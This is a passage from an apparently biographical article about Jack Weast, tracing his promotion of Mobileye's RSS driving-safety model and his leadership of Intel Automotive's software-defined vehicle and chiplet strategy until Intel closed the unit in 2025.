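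So the crash data address a different question from the one Weast wanted a standard to address, and a regulator needs answers to both. Calculating crash rates also requires companies to disclose their mileage, a kind of openness he did not stress. US companies must report crashes but not mileage, and of the operators IIHS studied, only Waymo supplied its driverless miles. Nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for the others, however clearly they explain how their cars make decisions.

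### Mobileye's interest in the standard

Weast adapted the argument to different audiences. The abstract of his 2019 keynote to software engineers, *An Open, Transparent, Industry-Driven Approach to AV Safety*, describes RSS as "open" and "non-proprietary" and invites the industry to use it as a starting point. According to Mobileye, a public-education group put him on an online panel with a Toyota researcher and a representative of the reinsurer Munich Reinsurance America. At a Reuters conference in 2021, he spoke about the approvals governments would have to give. For EE Times, he compared RSS in a human-driven car to the bumpers that keep a bad bowler's ball out of the gutter.

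Some of these appearances were close to advertising. Weast explained RSS at Mobileye's investor summit, and Intel sponsored the carmakers' podcast episode he appeared on in April 2022. In the EE Times interview, he promoted a new deal to supply the Chinese carmaker Geely with a hands-free driver-assistance system, and used that system to explain how RSS would brake a car. Mobileye stood to gain from a standard that resembled its model, because its products would need little change while competitors might have to redesign theirs.

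In the same interview, Weast answered that the standard would be technology-neutral. Nobody would have to use RSS or buy a particular chip or sensor, and with so many organisations involved, the result had to work for all of them. He also gave a commercial reason for cooperating, saying that without progress on safety, "there may not be an automated vehicle industry for us to sell into".

The published standard is consistent with that promise, but it is less neutral about how to build a car. A company can fairly easily show a regulator its software's assumptions if they are already explicit and adjustable, but it may struggle to say what software that learned to drive from examples assumes about the car ahead. Weast presented this difference as an advantage of Mobileye's approach, telling EE Times that a company without adjustable values would have much more work to do in cities where people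 drive differently.

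## What did Weast do at Intel after Mobileye?

Weast left Mobileye in April 2022, when he was already chief technology officer of Intel's Corporate Strategy Office. He took a new position at Intel that spring, but it is unclear whether this was his later job as vice president and general manager of Intel Automotive. The earliest dated use of that title is in a press release that Intel (2024) issued on 9 January. He was probably working on the automotive business by the middle of 2023. In Futurum Group's *Intel Automotive* (2024), an interview from the CES show that week, the analyst Patrick Moorhead remembered talking to Weast six to nine months earlier about customers who wanted Intel to make a serious return to cars.

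### How the business differed from Mobileye's

Mobileye's technology monitors the road and helps drive the car. Intel Automotive mostly sold processors for entertainment systems and instrument displays, and it wanted to sell central computers that would run much of the rest of the car. Weast told Futurum Group that taking Mobileye public had led Intel to ask what problems carmakers had beyond driver assistance. By Intel's count, its chips were in 50 million vehicles from 18 large carmakers. The unit was part of Intel's PC processor division and could use its designs.

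Intel's record with carmakers was weaker than those numbers make it appear. According to 42HOW's *Intel Rejoins the Automotive Industry with Strategic Partnerships* (2024), Google's first self-driving car, a Toyota Prius fitted out in 2009, had an Intel server processor. But Google converted only seven cars at first, and Intel saw little business in them. Intel put more effort into entertainment systems using its low-power Atom chip, and founded an industry group for them with BMW, General Motors and others. The carmakers did not want Intel to dominate cars as it had dominated PCs, so they brought in suppliers of chips based on the rival Arm design. Intel won many customers at first, but few followed through.

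### The argument for fewer computers

An electronic control unit is a small computer that usually runs one function, such as the seat heaters or electric windows. In *Pioneering Tomorrow's Vehicle Today*, an undated essay for Intel, Weast argued that carmakers had added these units one by one until a modern car had more than 100 of them, connected by over a mile of copper cable. He called this "technically and economically unsustainable". More than 20 years earlier, the computer industry had moved from single-purpose machines to powerful ones that many programs share. Weast wanted carmakers to do the same and build software-defined vehicles, whose functions run as programs on a few central computers.

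Marques McCammon, chief executive of the small luxury carmaker Karma, told Green Car Reports that he and Weast had shared a vision of such a car about a decade earlier. At the time, they were counterparts at Wind River, a software company that Intel had bought, with McCammon on the software side and Weast on the hardware side. McCammon's account is one of the few clues to Weast's work in the years before self-driving cars.

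In KrASIA's *Intel's new automotive play centers on modular chips, but will carmakers commit?*, Weast pointed out that merging the entertainment and driver-assistance computers might only take a car from 100 control units to 99, while carmakers wanted to halve the number. They would also have to combine many smaller functions. Air conditioning and seat heating, for example, may each have a chip today, although drivers rarely use both at once. If they shared a chip, the carmaker would have one less to buy, and the shared chip would be idle less often.

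When functions share a processor, one fault can affect several of them. Data centres deal with this through virtualisation, software that makes one processor behave like several separate machines. Intel brought the technique to its car chips. At CES in 2024, it showed 12 programs running at once across several operating systems, including PC games, video calls and e-mirrors, the screens that replace wing mirrors. Because a driver can't do without mirrors, the system has to keep them working even if a game freezes. A trade show demonstration is weak evidence that it would do so for the life of a car.

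A shared design can also move a job from one computer to another. Many electric cars monitor their surroundings with cameras while parked, usually using the power-hungry cabin computer. In *Intel's Whole-Vehicle Approach to Boost Automakers Profits*, Weast proposed giving this job to a zonal controller, a smaller computer that handles the devices in one part of the car, and waking the main computer only when necessary. At CES in January 2025, he said that Tesla's version of the feature used 40 to 50 watts constantly and that a zonal controller would need only a few. At 45 watts, a car parked for two weeks would use about 15 kilowatt-hours, a fifth of a 75 kilowatt-hour battery, compared with less than 1.5 kilowatt-hours at 4 watts.

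Some of Weast's other examples are less convincing. He suggested turning off the air-conditioning unit in winter in Detroit and the wiper unit in summer in Phoenix. But drivers use air conditioning in winter to clear a misted windscreen, and Phoenix has summer thunderstorms. The car would have to wake either unit almost instantly when it was needed, so the saving depends on how much power a unit uses to stay ready.

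The laptop was the model for all this. Weast had worked on laptops early in his career, and he told Futurum Group that the first ones were in effect desktop boards with a battery attached, designed to run at full power all the time. Battery life improved with the help of ACPI, a standard that lets a PC find and control each part that uses power. In January 2024, Intel agreed to chair a committee at the engineering society SAE International that would write a similar standard for vehicles, called J3311. Stellantis, the owner of Fiat and Jeep, was among the first members, and the committee hoped to have a draft within 12 to 18 months.

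Some carmakers had already shown that the basic idea works. According to Green Car Reports, the American electric-car maker Rivian cut the control units in two of its models from 17 to seven and removed 1.6 miles of wiring. Intel claimed that its design would allow 80% fewer control units, a 60% shorter wiring harness and at least 35% lower power consumption, but no complete production car used it yet. Rivian's result supports Weast's case for fewer computers, but it shows that a carmaker could reduce their number without Intel's design.

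### Open software and chiplets

Weast also argued that carmakers should not have to depend on one supplier. He wrote that moving a car's functions into software made little sense if the software tied the carmaker to one company's products. He promised that Intel would never force customers to use an operating system or programming interface that locked them into its hardware.

He made a similar offer for the hardware, using chiplets, which are small chips that a manufacturer combines in one package to work as a single processor. A carmaker that wants its own circuit, for instance to process camera images, normally has to add a separate chip or pay for a new processor. Intel offered to put the customer's chiplet next to its own and connect them through an industry standard called UCIe. It said this would be a fraction of the cost of a fully custom processor.

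Chiplets can also make the rest of the processor cheaper. The fastest parts need the newest manufacturing process, but simpler ones can use older, cheaper processes. Weast told KrASIA that most competitors sold the same large chip for basic and expensive cars, so the basic cars had capacity they never used. With chiplets, Intel could build a smaller version for basic cars.

This is a good argument about cost, but chiplets only partly protect a carmaker from depending on one supplier. Weast advertised Intel as the only supplier in the car industry that would integrate a customer's chiplet. If he was right, a carmaker that stopped working with Intel would have no other supplier to integrate its chiplet, even if the chiplet used a standard connection. Software written for open interfaces would be easier to move to another supplier.

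### From Las Vegas to Shanghai

Intel announced new products at four events in 16 months:

| Event | Main product | Planned use |
|---|---|---|
| CES, January 2024 | First processor for software-defined vehicles | Shipping in 2024 |
| China, August 2024 | First graphics processor for cars | In cars as soon as 2025 |
| CES, January 2025 | U310 control unit | In a Karma sports car due in 2026 |
| Auto Shanghai, April 2025 | Second processor, made of chiplets | In production cars by 2026 |

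The first customer for the 2024 processor was Geely's electric-car brand Zeekr, which wanted it for voice assistants and other entertainment. Intel also announced that it would buy Silicon Mobility, a French company that designed chips to control electric motors. Weast admitted to reporters that Intel had done "a pretty terrible job communicating our success in automotive". He presented Intel's chips as cheaper and more power-efficient than Nvidia's, which he said could not scale to ordinary cars if they needed 500 watts. But Zeekr was also an Nvidia customer, according to Reuters' *Intel challenges Nvidia, Qualcomm with 'AI PC' chips for cars* (2024).

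According to Intel (2024), a carmaker could use the main processor alone in cheaper models and add the graphics processor to expensive ones without rewriting the software. Weast called China "an ideal testing ground" because its companies develop electric cars quickly. Two Chinese suppliers, Neusoft and ThunderSoft, were already working on dashboard systems for the main processor.

Weast's keynote at CES in 2025 was about the whole vehicle. The U310 could control an electric car's motor or act as a zonal controller. Intel's *CES 2025* (2025) says it will recover up to 40% of the energy lost in the powertrain. Those losses are a small part of what the car uses, so the overall gain was 3% to 5%. Besides Karma, Stellantis's racing division planned to use the technology in Formula E, a championship for electric cars. Intel also announced a second graphics processor and a service with Amazon for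 developing car software in the cloud.

In Shanghai, Intel (2025) claimed that its second processor had up to ten times the AI performance of an older chip. The figure came from an internal projection that counted the new chip's dedicated AI circuits and assumed the older chip's speed boost was turned off. Intel's two new Chinese partners were ModelBest, which was making an offline voice assistant, and Black Sesame, which supplied driver-assistance chips. When reporters asked why Intel had not chosen Mobileye, Weast said that the platform was open and carmakers could decide. However, Intel's and Black Sesame's chips were still in separate packages, joined by a fast link. There is no record of any carmaker adding its own chiplet to an Intel processor.

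### Doubts about Intel's commitment

KrASIA reported that Intel had so far made little impact in China, where Qualcomm led the market for dashboard chips. More Chinese carmakers were also developing their own operating systems and vehicle platforms, and Intel would have to persuade them to give up some control. XPU.pub's *Intel Auto Business Runs Out of Gas* describes Intel's recent dashboard processors as repurposed laptop chips. They cost little to develop and were familiar to PC programmers, but phone processors such as Qualcomm's were smaller, more power-efficient and better at running Android. The Intel chips' lower efficiency was awkward because the company was promising carmakers lower power consumption.

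The most serious doubt was whether Intel would stay in the car market. Hodgson (2024), in *Intel Must Match Capability with Commitment to Conquer the Software-Defined Vehicle Market*, warned that carmakers' greatest fear was depending on a technology company that later left for more profitable markets. Cars stay in use for many years, and carmakers become nervous when a supplier treats a car as just another connected device. Weast's pitch did little to calm that fear, since he told Futurum Group that carmakers would soon design vehicles in 12 to 18 months, as the computer industry does, instead of four to five years. Hodgson saw Intel's purchase of Silicon Mobility and its help in writing a standard as signs of commitment.

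### The closure

Intel told employees in a memo on 24 June 2025, two months after the Shanghai show, that it would close the automotive business and lay off most of the staff. The Oregonian reported the memo, and Intel confirmed the decision the next day. Manufacturing Dive quoted Intel's reason: "We are refocusing on our core client and data center portfolio". The client business is mainly PC chips. Intel promised to honour its existing contracts with carmakers.

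Intel was making cuts across the company under a new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. Nusca (2025), in *Why Intel will shut down its automotive business*, linked the cuts to falling sales and a weak outlook, and noted that the automotive unit had never brought in much revenue. In January 2024, Weast had called it "one of our best growth opportunities". Intel did not say that the products had failed, and several had not had time to reach production. The closure did not affect Mobileye, which was a separate listed company, although Intel still owned most of it.

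In *Intel Pulls the Plug on Automotive*, Hodgson (2025) expected the sudden exit to hurt few carmakers directly, because Intel sold little to them, but thought it would alarm many others. He advised putting a layer of software between a car's programs and its chips, so that a carmaker could change suppliers without losing its work. Weast had been recommending much the same thing, and a customer that had followed his advice would have found it easier to replace Intel.

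No reliable source shows what Weast has done since the closure was announced. The Org still lists his old title, but this is not evidence that he still holds it.
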